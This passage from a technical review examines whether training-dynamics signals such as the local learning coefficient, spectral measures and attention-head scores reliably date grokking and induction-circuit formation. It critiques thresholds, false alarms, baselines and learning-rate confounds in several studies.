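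A wide range isn't enough evidence by itself. In the straight-line example, the procedure reports a single boundary at checkpoint 60 for every penalty from 1.39 to 7.5, a more than fivefold range. The report should therefore also include whether a boundary stays in place as others appear. This check is especially useful for HMMs, because adding a state requires refitting the whole model, which can move every boundary.

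Varying the slope tolerance is also not enough for LLC curves. A small wiggle caused by noise has a true turning point, so it passes at any tolerance. More smoothing removes these wiggles but can also merge real stages that are close together. A boundary is more credible if it appears across a range of tolerances and smoothing levels.

The remaining check is to repeat the training run with different random seeds. In the regression setting, Hoogland and colleagues find that the boundaries shift slightly between runs but keep their order, and their revised paper reports similar divisions for other seeds in both settings. The number of stages can still vary between seeds when the slope at a plateau is close to the tolerance. Suppose the smallest slope at a near-plateau averages 90 per cent of the tolerance, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the tolerance. If the slopes are normally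 distributed, the boundary will appear in about 69 per cent of runs, even if the underlying change happens in all of them. Reporting the smallest slope for each seed would show when a boundary is missing only because the slope narrowly exceeded the tolerance.

An extra boundary also renumbers all later ones, so researchers who compare runs should match boundaries by what changes in the model there. Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer language model alongside the two-layer one. In both, the predictions come closest to simple word-pair statistics at step 900, and the model starts to use token positions. Step 900 is the first LLC boundary in the two-layer model but the second in the one-layer model, where the LLC also falls between steps 400 and 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate why it falls.

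## Does weight-space geometry change before test accuracy does?

Researchers have measured the order of changes most often in grokking. The jump in test accuracy is easy to see, and it can come tens of thousands of steps after the network has fitted its training examples, which leaves plenty of time for another signal to change first. The lead is

lead = step at which test accuracy counts as high − step of the signal's alarm

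so a positive lead means that the alarm came first. Both steps depend on a rule that a researcher has to choose.

An older approach used only the loss. In 2023, Notsawo and colleagues used slow oscillations in the learning curve over the first few epochs to predict whether a run would eventually grok. There is little evidence on timing for the LLC. The course project on modular addition and multiplication found that runs whose LLC fell earlier also tended to grok earlier, but it doesn't show whether the LLC fell before grokking within a run.

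### Five signals and their alarms

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how much the order of two training steps matters. One copy of the network takes a gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, and another copy takes them in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the sizes of the steps:

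D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ is the list of weights, η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point. If the loss has no curvature, a step on A leaves the gradient on B unchanged, so both copies end with the same weights and D is 0.

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, use the singular values s₁, s₂, … of a matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. Their participation ratio is the effective-dimension formula from the comparison of 53 measures, with squared singular values in place of variances:

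r₂ = (sum of s²)² / (sum of s⁴)

The signal is 1/r₂, which rises as a few directions come to dominate.

The other three signals measure what the network computes, so they contrast with weight-space geometry. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026; not the Truong of the ruptures package) track the spread of the network's internal representations just before the output layer in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They apply the prediction-entropy formula to the principal components' shares of the variance and divide by log d, where d is the number of dimensions. The result, H, is 1 if the variance is equal in all directions and 0 if it lies in a single direction.

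In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) uses held-out examples to measure how well the same layer separates the possible answers. The measure, also called ILDR, is the average squared distance between class centres divided by the average squared distance of examples from their own class centre.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, use the network's outputs. They record the log-probability of the correct answer for 100 training examples and summarise these values with 19 quantiles. Within each window of training, they fit a linear rule for how the quantiles evolve. The signal is the residual, ‖observed − reconstructed‖ / ‖observed‖, which is large when the linear rule fits the change in outputs poorly.

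| Signal | Alarm | Onset of grokking (test accuracy) | Runs | Lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect, SCAN | Above 20 and above 10 times its early baseline | 98% at three evaluations in a row | 12 | 800 to 112,000 in 11 runs, no alarm in one |
| Commutator defect, Dyck | Same | Same | 15 | 200 to 65,000 |
| Participation ratio | 80% of its eventual change | 80% of its eventual change | 12 | Median 360 |
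| Representation entropy | Falls by more than 0.05 in 1,000 steps | 99% | 10 | Mean 1,020 |
| ILDR | Above 2.5 times its value at step 3,000 | 95% | 8 | Mean 950 |
| Output residual | Above 10 times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows | 99% | 5 | Median 1,068 in four runs, late in one |

In the SCAN task, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of brackets and outputs how many are open at each position. The other results in the table come from modular arithmetic. For SCAN and Dyck, the table includes only runs that grokked. The ranges for these two tasks are wide because the runs used different learning rates.

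### The lead depends on when accuracy counts as high

In one of Xu's Dyck runs, the alarm comes at step 900. Test accuracy first reaches 98 per cent at the same step, but does not stay there for three evaluations in a row until step 11,900. The alarm's lead is therefore 11,000 steps under the table's rule and zero if measured to the first crossing. Requiring several evaluations in a row is sensible because this run has a high learning rate, and accuracy in such runs crosses 98 per cent more than 80 times. But for much of the 11,000-step lead, the network already solves most of the test problems on and off.

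The choice of how to date grokking also matters at moderate learning rates. In a separate analysis of six runs, Xu dates it to the first evaluation at which accuracy reaches 95 per cent. The alarms occur at the same steps as before, but their average lead falls from 4,733 steps to 800 on Dyck and from 5,767 to 2,033 on SCAN. All six leads are still positive. The weaker signals are less robust to the change. In one Dyck run, the share of the weights' movement that lies along a single direction peaks at step 600. That is 2,300 steps before accuracy settles above 98 per cent, but accuracy first reaches 95 per cent at that same step, so the lead is zero by the earlier date.

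The signal's date also depends on which part of the signal is used to date it. Wang and colleagues measure leads from the step at which the residual first stays above its alarm level. In runs with a weight decay of 1 and windows of 500 steps, the residual peaks at step 4,374 on average, whereas test accuracy reaches 99 per cent at step 3,387. The signal would therefore lag test accuracy by almost 1,000 steps if it were dated by its peak.

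Shihab and colleagues smooth both curves in the same way and date each by the point at which it has completed the same fraction of its eventual change, so that they don't compare the start of one change with the end of another. The median lead is 330 updates at a fraction of 0.7, 360 at 0.8 (95 per cent interval 260 to 470) and 390 at 0.9. The lead barely depends on the fraction, which is reassuring. The rule requires the final value of each curve, so it can show afterwards that one curve changed earlier but can't give a warning during training.

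### A falling signal can always lead

Suppose a signal declines in a straight line from 1 at step 0 to 0 at step 20,000 in every run, and three runs grok at steps 8,000, 11,000 and 14,000. The signal contains no information about when a run will grok. Yet a researcher who picks the threshold afterwards can have the signal cross it before all three runs grok, after all three, or somewhere in between.

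| Threshold | Step at which the signal crosses it | Leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 7,000 | 1,000, 4,000 and 7,000 |
| 0.45 | 11,000 | −3,000, 0 and 3,000 |
| 0.25 | 15,000 | −7,000, −4,000 and −1,000 |

A steadily falling signal will cross a threshold before grokking in every run if the threshold is set above the signal's highest value at grokking across those runs. Choosing the threshold on some runs and measuring the lead on others avoids this problem.

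Truong and colleagues propose a critical entropy of 0.609, the average entropy at the step where their runs grok. This corresponds to the middle row of the table, so some runs should cross it early and others late. In three of the five replication runs for which they list individual values, the entropy was still above 0.609 at grokking. In their abstract, they attribute the mean lead of 1,020 steps to crossing this threshold, but that lead was measured with their other rule, a drop of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. The drop preceded grokking in all ten runs, though with so few runs the true rate could still be as low as 69 per cent.

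They also fit a formula that forecasts the grokking step from the current entropy, and they report an average advance warning of 12,370 steps. They count the warning from when the forecast first comes within 20 per cent of the true step, which nobody can identify during training because the true step isn't known yet. The error of about 4 per cent that they quote is for forecasts made just before grokking, which give little warning.

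The other alarm rules are less open to hindsight. Xu carried over the tenfold rise and the floor of 20 from earlier experiments on modular arithmetic. Golwala chose the factor of 2.5 using only one seed, but the main experiments did not use that seed. Wang and colleagues set their factor of 10 by rule of thumb and then tried the alarm on two groups of seeds. It worked on one group but produced no alarms on the other, even though five of those runs grokked, so a threshold chosen without hindsight can still fail to transfer to new seeds.

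### False alarms and unfinished runs

A detector that raises an alarm in every run will raise one before every case of grokking. An early alarm therefore means little unless we also know the share of non-grokking runs that trigger one. Wang and colleagues give the fullest account of this trade-off between early warning and false alarms, for 5 runs that grok and 12 that do not.

| Alarm rule | Early alarms in grokking runs | False alarms | Median lead |
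|---|---|---|---|
| Residual above 5 times baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Above 10 times baseline in two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Above 20 times baseline once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The more sensitive rule raises an alarm about 700 steps earlier, but it also does so in nearly every run that doesn't grok. The median lead of 1,068 steps excludes the grokking run with a late alarm. Including that run reduces the median to 574 steps, with an interval from −226 to 2,426.

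Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay. This means only that none of the controls grokked, and Xu does not say how many set off the alarm. That number matters because, in the earlier modular-arithmetic experiments, the defect grew 30 to 50 times in runs that never grokked. That growth satisfies the tenfold part of the rule, although the floor of 20 may have blocked some alarms. For entropy, Truong and colleagues give a counterexample. In a simpler network without attention, H fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below their critical value, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Golwala has no unmodified runs that fail to grok, so ILDR's false-alarm rate is unknown.

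Whether a run counts as never grokking depends on how long it is trained. Wang and colleagues stop at 6,000 steps, but they mention that some runs without weight decay generalise only after 500,000. An alarm in such a run would be judged false if training stopped at 6,000 steps, but could count as a very early warning if training continued. A study therefore needs to state in advance how soon grokking must follow an alarm for the alarm to count as correct, for example within 5,000 steps.

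A run that ends before the event is censored, meaning we know only that the event lies beyond the last step. Dropping such runs biases the result. For example, if five leads are 100, 200, 300, more than 500 and more than 600 steps, the median is 300, but it falls to 200 if the two censored runs are dropped. Shihab and colleagues count their censored runs, which make up 2 of 12 at 0.9 of the eventual change.

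The count should also include runs with no alarm. Xu describes the SCAN result as 11 successes out of 11, but a twelfth run grokked at step 2,500 without setting off the alarm, so the defect gave a warning in 11 of 12 runs.

### Can a simpler rule do as well?

The simplest baseline is an alarm at step 1,000 of every run, regardless of what the network is doing. This fixed alarm comes before grokking in all 27 of Xu's SCAN and Dyck runs that grokked, while the defect's alarm comes before it in 26. The fixed alarm's average lead is also slightly longer, at about 14,500 steps against 13,400 on Dyck, and 18,500 against 18,000 on the 11 SCAN runs in which the defect gave an alarm. Step 1,000 is chosen with hindsight, and the fixed alarm would be false in every run that never groks. Still, the comparison shows that a signal can have a long lead because grokking happens late, even if the signal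 carries no information.

The same clock explains most of Xu's scaling law. Across the SCAN runs, Xu finds that the lead grows as the grokking step raised to the power 1.18 (R² = 0.990), and interprets the exponent above 1 as a universal property of the transition. The clock's lead is the grokking step minus 1,000, and fitting the same formula to its leads on the same 11 runs gives an exponent of 1.21 (R² = 0.985). Any alarm that goes off early, at roughly the same step in every run, will produce an exponent above 1, because the lead becomes a larger share of the steps before grokking as grokking gets later.

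Shrinking gradients could also explain a rise in the defect, D. To leading order, the distance between the two end points in Xu's formula is proportional to curvature times gradient size, but the formula divides that distance by the gradient size twice. If the gradients become ten times smaller while the curvature stays the same, D becomes ten times larger. The defect could therefore rise simply because the network has fitted its training examples. Curvature often shrinks too when a network becomes confident, so this may not be what happened, but an alarm based on gradient size alone would test the explanation with little computation.

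The usual comparison is with the weight norm. Golwala finds that an alarm triggered when the norm falls to 75 per cent of its value at step 3,000 comes after grokking in all eight runs, by 450 steps on average. A 90 per cent cutoff would have triggered the alarm earlier if the norm was falling steadily. A fair test would use the best threshold for each signal at the same false-alarm rate.

Wang and colleagues come closer to this. They use one group of seeds to choose separate thresholds for the residual and the weight norm, aiming for false alarms in half of the non-grokking runs, and then apply the thresholds to another group. The residual gives an early alarm in three of four grokking runs, with a median lead of 273.5 steps, and the norm gives none. But the norm is much better for distinguishing runs that grok from runs that don't. A randomly chosen grokking run has a higher maximum norm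 than a non-grokking one about 98 per cent of the time, and a higher maximum residual only 41 per cent of the time. The maximum can come after grokking, so this result doesn't show that the norm gives early warning.

ILDR uses labelled test examples, so anyone who can compute it could instead set an alarm for when test accuracy reaches, say, 5 per cent. Golwala reports test accuracy 200 steps after the ILDR alarm in five runs. In four of them it was already above 30 per cent, whereas guessing would give about 1 per cent. Most of the reported lead may therefore be the time accuracy takes to climb from its first visible rise to 95 per cent.

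### Other tasks, data sizes and weight decay

Signals that lead on one task don't always lead on another. Truong and colleagues also trained networks to compose permutations of five objects, the group S₅. All ten runs grokked, but the entropy alarm came before grokking in only five. They attribute this to the 1,000-step window, which is long compared with the average grokking time of 4,380 steps. That is plausible, but it means the alarm rule doesn't carry over to faster transitions.

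In Golwala's single run on S₅, the ILDR alarm came at step 5,400 and grokking at step 20,200. The weight-norm alarm came at step 7,600, which was 12,600 steps before grokking, although it lagged in every modular-arithmetic run. Whether the weight norm leads or lags therefore depends on the task. In Xu's runs, the timing of changes in the share of weight movement along one direction also depends on the task. On Dyck, this share starts to fall before accuracy settles, but on SCAN it keeps rising through the transition.

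ILDR's lead over grokking also varies with the amount of training data. On modular multiplication, the lead is 3,400 steps when the network trains on 20 per cent of the problems and 500 steps at 30 per cent. At 40 per cent, ILDR lags by 500 steps, and at 50 per cent the alarm and grokking come at the same step. Golwala attributes this to representations and accuracy improving together when data are plentiful. The alarm rule is a simpler possible explanation. It takes its baseline at step 3,000, and the 40 per cent run groks at exactly that step, so the alarm couldn't have come first. The 50 per cent run groks at step 3,100, the next evaluation. An earlier baseline would be needed to tell the explanations apart.

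Wang and colleagues find shorter leads on modular multiplication than on addition, and some failures when they change the training fraction.

There is little evidence on how these detectors perform when weight decay changes. The main experiments of Xu, Golwala, and Truong and colleagues all use a weight decay of 1.0. Wang and colleagues train with several values, but they exclude the runs with a weight decay of 2 from their detection scores because those runs generalise without a long delay. So nobody has shown that a fixed alarm still comes before the rise in test accuracy when weight decay changes, even though weight decay strongly affects when a network groks. All the runs also use small networks on synthetic tasks, and forecasting in language models is a separate problem.

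### Does coming first mean causing grokking?

A signal can change before test accuracy jumps because it causes the jump, because both have a common cause, or because its detector is more sensitive. Intervening on the signal can help distinguish these cases, but only if the intervention changes little else.

Xu finds the main directions in which the weights moved during a normal run, then retrains from the same starting weights and removes the part of each gradient that lies outside those directions. On SCAN, this delays grokking to about step 28,500, compared with steps 9,500 to 17,500 in normal runs. On Dyck, it delays grokking from about step 2,900 to step 4,500. Xu concludes that movement outside the main directions is necessary for grokking, but the models still grok without it on both tasks, so these results support only the claim that removing it delays grokking. Removing part of every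 gradient also restricts learning in general, which might itself slow grokking.

Attempts to increase the defect have mixed results. A single push to the weights roughly halves the time to grokking on Dyck, prevents grokking within the training budget on SCAN, and has no effect on modular arithmetic. If a higher defect were enough to cause grokking, the push should have sped up grokking on all three tasks.

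Truong and colleagues intervene on the representations directly, blending each example's representation with 10 per cent of another's during training to keep the entropy high. Grokking then comes 5,020 steps later on average, and 8,304 steps later when they also hold the weight norm to its normal course. The second figure probably understates the delay because it excludes 2 of the 30 runs, which hadn't grokked by step 50,000. Counting them as grokking at that step would raise the average delay to about 10,100 steps. This is good evidence that the blending slows grokking. But all ten runs in the basic version of the experiment still grokked, even though, according to Truong and colleagues, the blending keeps entropy above the critical value. If it does, crossing that value isn't necessary for grokking. They also acknowledge that blending may disturb the gradients in other ways.

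Golwala changes the optimizer's settings when the ILDR alarm goes off. Cutting weight decay to a tenth at that point delays grokking from step 5,567 to 16,267 on average, while raising the learning rate brings it forward to 4,900. The delay is large, but weight decay affects grokking whether or not anyone measures ILDR, and Golwala does not test the same change at another time. The speed-up is small compared with the variation between repeats. Two unmodified runs on the same task with the same seed grok at steps 5,000 and 6,400.

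Wang and colleagues compared halving the learning rate when the residual set off the alarm with halving it at a fixed step or a random step, using ten runs for each. Waiting for the alarm gave no reliable speed-up over the other schedules, and it prevented grokking in one run.

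## Do signals from single attention heads or layers give different dates from whole-model signals?

A grokking network learns one task, so most of the network takes part in the transition. But a language model learns many skills, and a new one may depend on only a few attention heads. A signal that combines all the heads can miss the change in those few or date it late.

Suppose a network has 16 heads, each with an attention score of 0.02. At step 5,000 one head's score jumps to 0.90, and at step 12,000 seven more heads jump to 0.90. The average across heads rises to 0.075 at the first jump and to 0.46 at the second. A threshold of 0.4 therefore dates the change to step 5,000 using the first head's score, but to step 12,000 using the average.

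Averaging also reduces noise, but by less than it shrinks the jump. If each score fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the first head's jump is 17.6 standard deviations high in its own score. In the average, the jump is 16 times smaller and the noise only four times smaller, so the jump is 4.4 standard deviations high. With 128 heads, it would be only 1.6 standard deviations high, and most detectors would miss it.

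Xu's counts of attention sinks, the heads that mostly attend to the first token, show this delay in a real model. Pythia 1B has 16 layers of eight heads. In its fifth layer, no head is a sink at step 3,000, and seven of the eight are sinks at step 10,000. Across the whole network, the share of sinks is 46 per cent at step 38,000 and above half only at the last checkpoint, step 143,000. A detector that marks when half the heads have become sinks therefore gives a date at least 28,000 steps later for the network than for that layer. The first four layers never acquire a sink, which limits the network's share to 75 per cent.

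The loss is an average over tokens, so it can hide changes in the same way. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each of which depends on three of the 16 input bits. The network learns the output bits abruptly and at different times. Learning one bit perfectly lowers that bit's loss by 0.69 but lowers the average over all 16 by only 0.043. The average loss still shows clear plateaus and drops in this task, and one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, coincides with two heads focusing on the right inputs. The dilution can be far greater in ordinary text, where a skill that lowers the loss by 2 on one token in a thousand lowers the average by 0.002.

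A change in a few heads can also be obvious in the loss if it helps with many tokens. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), by Angelica Chen and colleagues, followed masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. Within a short window of training, some heads began attending to grammatically related words, and the loss dropped steeply at the same time. The models' grammatical skills improved afterwards. The loss and the heads therefore gave about the same date, and the behavioural test gave a later one.

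### The induction circuit, head by head

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token and stores information about it at the current position. The induction head can then attend to a position where the stored token matches the current token. Hoogland and colleagues tracked both parts of this circuit in their two-layer language model.

They also measured whether the heads were connected. Heads write their outputs into a shared set of activations, from which later heads read. The composition score measures how strongly a later head reads what an earlier one writes:

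K-composition = ‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

The earlier head writes through the matrix W_OV, and the matrix W_QK determines where the later head attends. The score depends only on the weights, so it can change before any attention pattern does.

| Signal | When it starts to change |
|---|---|
| Composition between the heads that later form the circuit | Near the start of the second stage (steps 900 to 6,500) |
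| Previous-token attention in the first layer | Third stage (6,500 to 8,500), continuing in the fourth |
| Prefix matching in the two future induction heads | Fourth stage (8,500 to 17,000) |
| In-context learning | Fourth stage |

In-context learning here means the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, which falls when the model makes better use of earlier text. The connection between the heads starts to form at least about 7,000 steps before the behaviour changes. Dating the circuit by composition puts it near the first LLC boundary, while dating it by prefix matching puts it after the third.

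Hoogland and colleagues place these changes in stages and don't give a step for each head, so we can't calculate exactly how many steps they come before the LLC boundaries. The fourth stage alone lasts 8,500 steps. The whole-model LLC also barely changes in the third stage, when the previous-token heads begin to form. It falls by 1.57, compared with rises of 22.5 in the second stage and 8.62 in the fourth. The plateau rule finds boundaries on either side of this dip, but the LLC curve alone doesn't show that the dip is related to previous-token heads.

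### The refined local learning coefficient

The LLC can be restricted to part of a network. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did this for the same kind of two-layer language model. (This is not the Wang of the output-residual study.) They freeze every weight outside one head and ask how much that head's weights can change without raising the loss. If V(t) is the volume of settings for the head's weights that raise the loss by less than t, the refined coefficient is

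λ = −lim log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)] as t approaches zero

If a single weight has a quadratic effect on the loss, halving t shrinks the allowed interval by a factor of √2, so λ is 1/2, as in the ordinary definition. The estimator also stays the same, except that the sampler changes only the chosen head's weights.

The other refinement changes the data on which the sampler measures the loss. The data can be computer code, for example, even though the network trained on mixed text. A head that matters little for code then gets a low value. Combining the two refinements gives one curve for each pair of head and dataset.

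The heads' refined LLCs don't add up to the whole-model LLC. For the loss w₁²w₂² at the origin, fixing either weight at zero makes the loss flat in the other, so each weight has a refined LLC of 0, but the pair has an LLC of 1/2. A rise in the whole-model LLC can therefore come from how components interact, so a researcher can't always trace it to a particular head.

Wang and colleagues find that the heads' curves are similar at first and then diverge. They grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, and the groups matched the heads' functions at the end of training, such as previous-token attention or induction. The two induction heads end with nearly the same value on ordinary text, but one has a much higher value on code. The refined curves also show in-context learning developing at a different time in each head, within a period that appears as one stage in the global LLC.

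Wang and colleagues computed the refined LLC for individual attention heads on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams (common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps). During the third stage, the values start to fall for first-layer heads that handle multigrams but rise for second-layer heads. These opposite changes may help explain why the whole-model LLC changes so little in that stage, although Wang and colleagues don't test this.

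Wang and colleagues interpret the fall as a change of role, in which first-layer heads stop storing some simple multigrams and start supplying information to second-layer heads, which handle more complex ones such as nested brackets. Composition between the two groups starts to rise in the fourth stage. An intervention supports this interpretation. They removed the first-layer heads' contribution only from the input of one second-layer head that matches brackets. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the point in training when the role should have changed.

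The refined LLC also starts to fall for the second-layer heads in the fifth stage, where Hoogland and colleagues had found no significant changes. This turn may be a boundary that only the component signal detects. It hasn't been dated yet, because Wang and colleagues use the global stages for reference and don't apply the plateau rule to each head. The global LLC also splits the fifth stage in three of five seeds, so it may also detect the turn in some runs.

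### Can one early head forecast induction?

If previous-token heads form first, their appearance could be used to forecast induction. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on public models and on small networks trained for the purpose. The warning signal is the highest previous-token score of any head in the early layers, so one strong head is enough to raise it. The event to be forecast is a jump in copying skill, measured by how much better the model predicts a random sequence the second time it appears.

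In five suites of Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the precursor rises before the event. At 1.07 billion training tokens, the precursor is 0.37, about ten times its baseline, while the best induction score is 0.019. At the next checkpoint, the induction score is 0.93. Howe gives one set of figures for all the suites, and the 0.93 matches the smallest model's score.

The comparison signal was the training loss, with an alarm threshold chosen after trying all the thresholds. The precursor's alarm still came earlier in four of the five suites, and it never came after the event. Howe's preregistered prediction was wrong in both directions, because the precursor led by more than predicted and the loss also gave a warning one checkpoint before the event.

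The leads ranged from one to eight checkpoints, and the longest is suspicious. The event falls at about step 1,000 in all five suites, so if Howe probed every public checkpoint, a precursor eight checkpoints earlier would appear at step 4, when the network has hardly started to learn. All five suites also acquire induction, so the result can't be used to estimate how often the precursor gives a false alarm.

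Howe found the same order in two other model families. In the first generation of OLMo, the precursor had formed by 8 billion tokens and copying appeared at 12 billion. Xu's counts for an OLMo model give the opposite order. The model has three induction heads at 23 billion tokens but doesn't reach 30 previous-token heads until 117 billion. Both results can be true, because an induction circuit needs only one or two good previous-token heads. Previous-token heads appear before induction when the signal is the strongest head, and after it when the signal is a count of heads.

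Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia runs with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and a repetition skill appears at different times in different seeds. These runs might show whether the precursor explains why one run acquires induction later than another. Howe overlooks them in arguing that public models could not show this because there is only one run for each configuration. The gaps between checkpoints would still hide small differences in timing.

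Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. They acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, in almost the same order across runs (rank correlation 0.977). The date when the loss crossed a threshold predicted the order equally well but came only 50 steps before induction. Howe chose that threshold through an unrestricted search, probably for the best ranking. The loss would have crossed a higher threshold earlier, so comparing the two leads isn't fair unless the search also rewarded early warning.

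The precursor predicts the event more precisely than a fixed training step does. An interval placed at the same steps in every run would have to be about 1,750 steps wide to contain the event in all 30 runs. Howe used half of the runs to set an interval 300 steps wide, starting 825 steps after the alarm, and it contained the event in all 15 of the other runs.

### False alarms and changed settings

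Howe also trained networks that could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The table gives the results for an alarm based on the precursor alone. Howe settled on the rule before doing the second and third tests, which used new runs.

| Test | Forecast intervals that contained the event | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
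| Original setting | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Language that rewards previous-token attention | Not given | 10 of 10 |

Howe designed the last test to defeat the precursor rule. In the first three tests, the next token depends only on the current one unless a sequence repeats, so attending to the previous token is useful only for copying. In the last test, the previous token also helps predict the next one directly, so previous-token heads form whether or not induction can follow, and the alarm goes off in every blocked run.

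A stricter rule waits until the precursor and an early rise in copying skill are both present at the same evaluation. It gave no false alarms in that language and a median lead of 1,900 steps, and Howe reports no false alarms across 33 blocked runs. The paper calls these rates certified, which is too strong, because with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as 11 per cent overall, and 31 per cent in the language that rewards previous-token attention, which had ten runs.

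The fixed interval also fails when training speeds up or slows down. Halving the learning rate made the lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came fairly consistently at 84 per cent of the way from the start of training to the event. Howe replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This interval contained the event in all five runs at a new learning rate. Full coverage is less impressive, however, because the interval for an alarm at step 5,500 is 1,375 steps wide, more than four times the original width.

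Choosing a precursor requires knowing how the skill works. Howe also tried a spectral indicator that doesn't require this, in grokking experiments rather than on Pythia. It first appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but then failed a preregistered confirmation test. It raised false alarms in new blocked runs, and it had mostly detected the intervention Howe used to shift grokking, not grokking itself. The LLC has not passed a comparable test, though this result doesn't show that it would fail in the same way.

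### Which heads should the signal follow?

Researchers often find the important heads in the finished model and trace them back through training. Xu shows that this misses heads that are among the first to pass a screen for induction but no longer pass it at the end. In three models with about a billion active parameters, only 29 to 33 per cent of the heads in either the first group to pass or the final group were in both.

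In OLMoE, the scores of the two strongest early induction heads fall from 165 and 156 times a uniform baseline to 3 and 1 times by the end of training. A detector applied only to those heads would show induction disappearing. Applying it to the heads that are strongest at the end would date induction too late, since one of them rises from 25 to 165 times the baseline over the same period. Using the highest score across all heads at each checkpoint would date the skill better. The dates of individual heads are still useful for studying how the circuit is reorganised.

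Signals can give several dates even for a single head. In Pythia 1B, the head that ends training as the strongest induction head doesn't pass Xu's induction threshold until 6.3 billion tokens. But its spectral signal, which measures how many directions its outputs spread over, has already risen from 2.6 to 27 by 0.54 billion tokens. The signal then drops to 13 before reaching 48. The early rise shows that the head's outputs had changed, but not that they had started to support induction.

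Some skills also need several heads together. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from a later Pythia checkpoint into an earlier one, and recovered more of a skill when they copied more heads. They chose the 16 heads with the largest individual effects, which requires a checkpoint where the model already has the skill. If one necessary head forms later than another, dating the skill by the earlier head gives a date that is too early.

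Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, followed individual neurons in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model at every early training step. For each of 14 tasks, they picked the 1 per cent of neurons (983) with the largest estimated positive effect on the answer. They then measured the share of these neurons that two related grammar tasks had in common. In one run, the share jumped by 0.067 at step 19 and by 0.154 at step 80. In another, the jumps came around steps 24 and 75.

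Before training, the overlap was 0.153, compared with 0.01 for randomly chosen neurons. Part of the shared structure therefore came from the network's design and the tasks, and a threshold of 0.1 would have dated its formation to step 0. Which neurons were in the shared set also kept changing. In the first run, 1,124 neurons entered and left it at least three times, so tracking single neurons would give many more stage boundaries than tracking the overlap.

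The size of a jump in standard deviations depends on which steps are used to estimate the noise. Li and Li report the larger jump as 20.4 standard deviations when they use the quiet first 17 steps and 6.2 when they use the whole run, so it stands out either way. The smaller jump, at step 19, falls from 8.9 to about 2.7 standard deviations, and a larger change of 0.074 occurs at step 23, during what they call a plateau. Both runs have an early jump, but its date is much less certain than the later jump's.

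### Many components, many chances of a false boundary

A researcher who examines every head has many chances to find a boundary by chance. If noise gives each head a 1 per cent chance of a false boundary, and the heads are independent, the chance of at least one false boundary is 15 per cent with 16 heads and 92 per cent with 256. To keep the overall chance below 5 per cent with 256 heads, the chance for each head must be below about 0.02 per cent.

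The same problem affects matches between detectors. Suppose each of 16 heads changes at a random time, distributed uniformly on a log scale from step 100 to step 50,000. The chance that at least one changes within 0.1 decades of the LLC boundary at step 8,500 is 71 per cent. A head that agrees with the boundary is therefore weak evidence if the researcher chose that head after looking at all the dates.

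Real heads can produce misleading scores too. At five Pythia checkpoints, Xu measured attention to random positions instead of the position that induction requires. Nearly all the scores were about 2 or lower, but the highest reached 767, and at three of the checkpoints the highest random-position score exceeded the highest induction score. Some heads focus sharply on one position, and a random target occasionally falls there. A search for any head with an extreme score would find these cases, so Xu sets the noise level from the 99th percentile of the random-position scores. At each checkpoint, 20 to 43 of the 128 heads exceed that level, compared with about 1.3 expected by chance.

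Choosing one head in advance avoids searching across heads but doesn't carry over to other seeds, because head 6 in one run may not do the same job as head 6 in another. The rule has to identify a head by what it does, as Howe's precursor does by taking the highest previous-token score in the early layers. The control must then use the same maximum. In the ten blocked runs without repetition, that maximum never exceeded 0.061, below the alarm threshold of 0.10. This comparison accounts for the number of heads, because any head could have set off the alarm.

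## Can learning-rate changes and loss spikes make detectors agree for the wrong reason?

Two detectors can agree by luck or because one outside event disturbs both signals. A cut in the learning rate can be such an event, since researchers usually fix the learning-rate schedule before training. After a cut, several signals can change within a few hundred steps, even if the network learns nothing new.

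A model with a single weight w and the loss w²/2 shows the effect on the loss. Suppose that each gradient contains random noise with a variance of 40, because each batch is only a sample of the data. The weight then jitters around zero, and the average loss is

40η / (2(2 − η))

where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.01 the average loss is 0.10. If the schedule cuts η to 0.005, the loss falls to 0.05, and 90 per cent of that fall takes about 230 steps. The weight still averages zero, so the model is no closer to the solution on average, but a changepoint procedure could report a boundary.

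The LLC estimate can move at the same time because its formula subtracts the checkpoint's loss. If the learning-rate cut lowers that loss by 0.05 and the sampler still explores the same region, the estimate rises by 1.1 at the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model. The LLC in that model changes by only 1.57 over the whole third stage.

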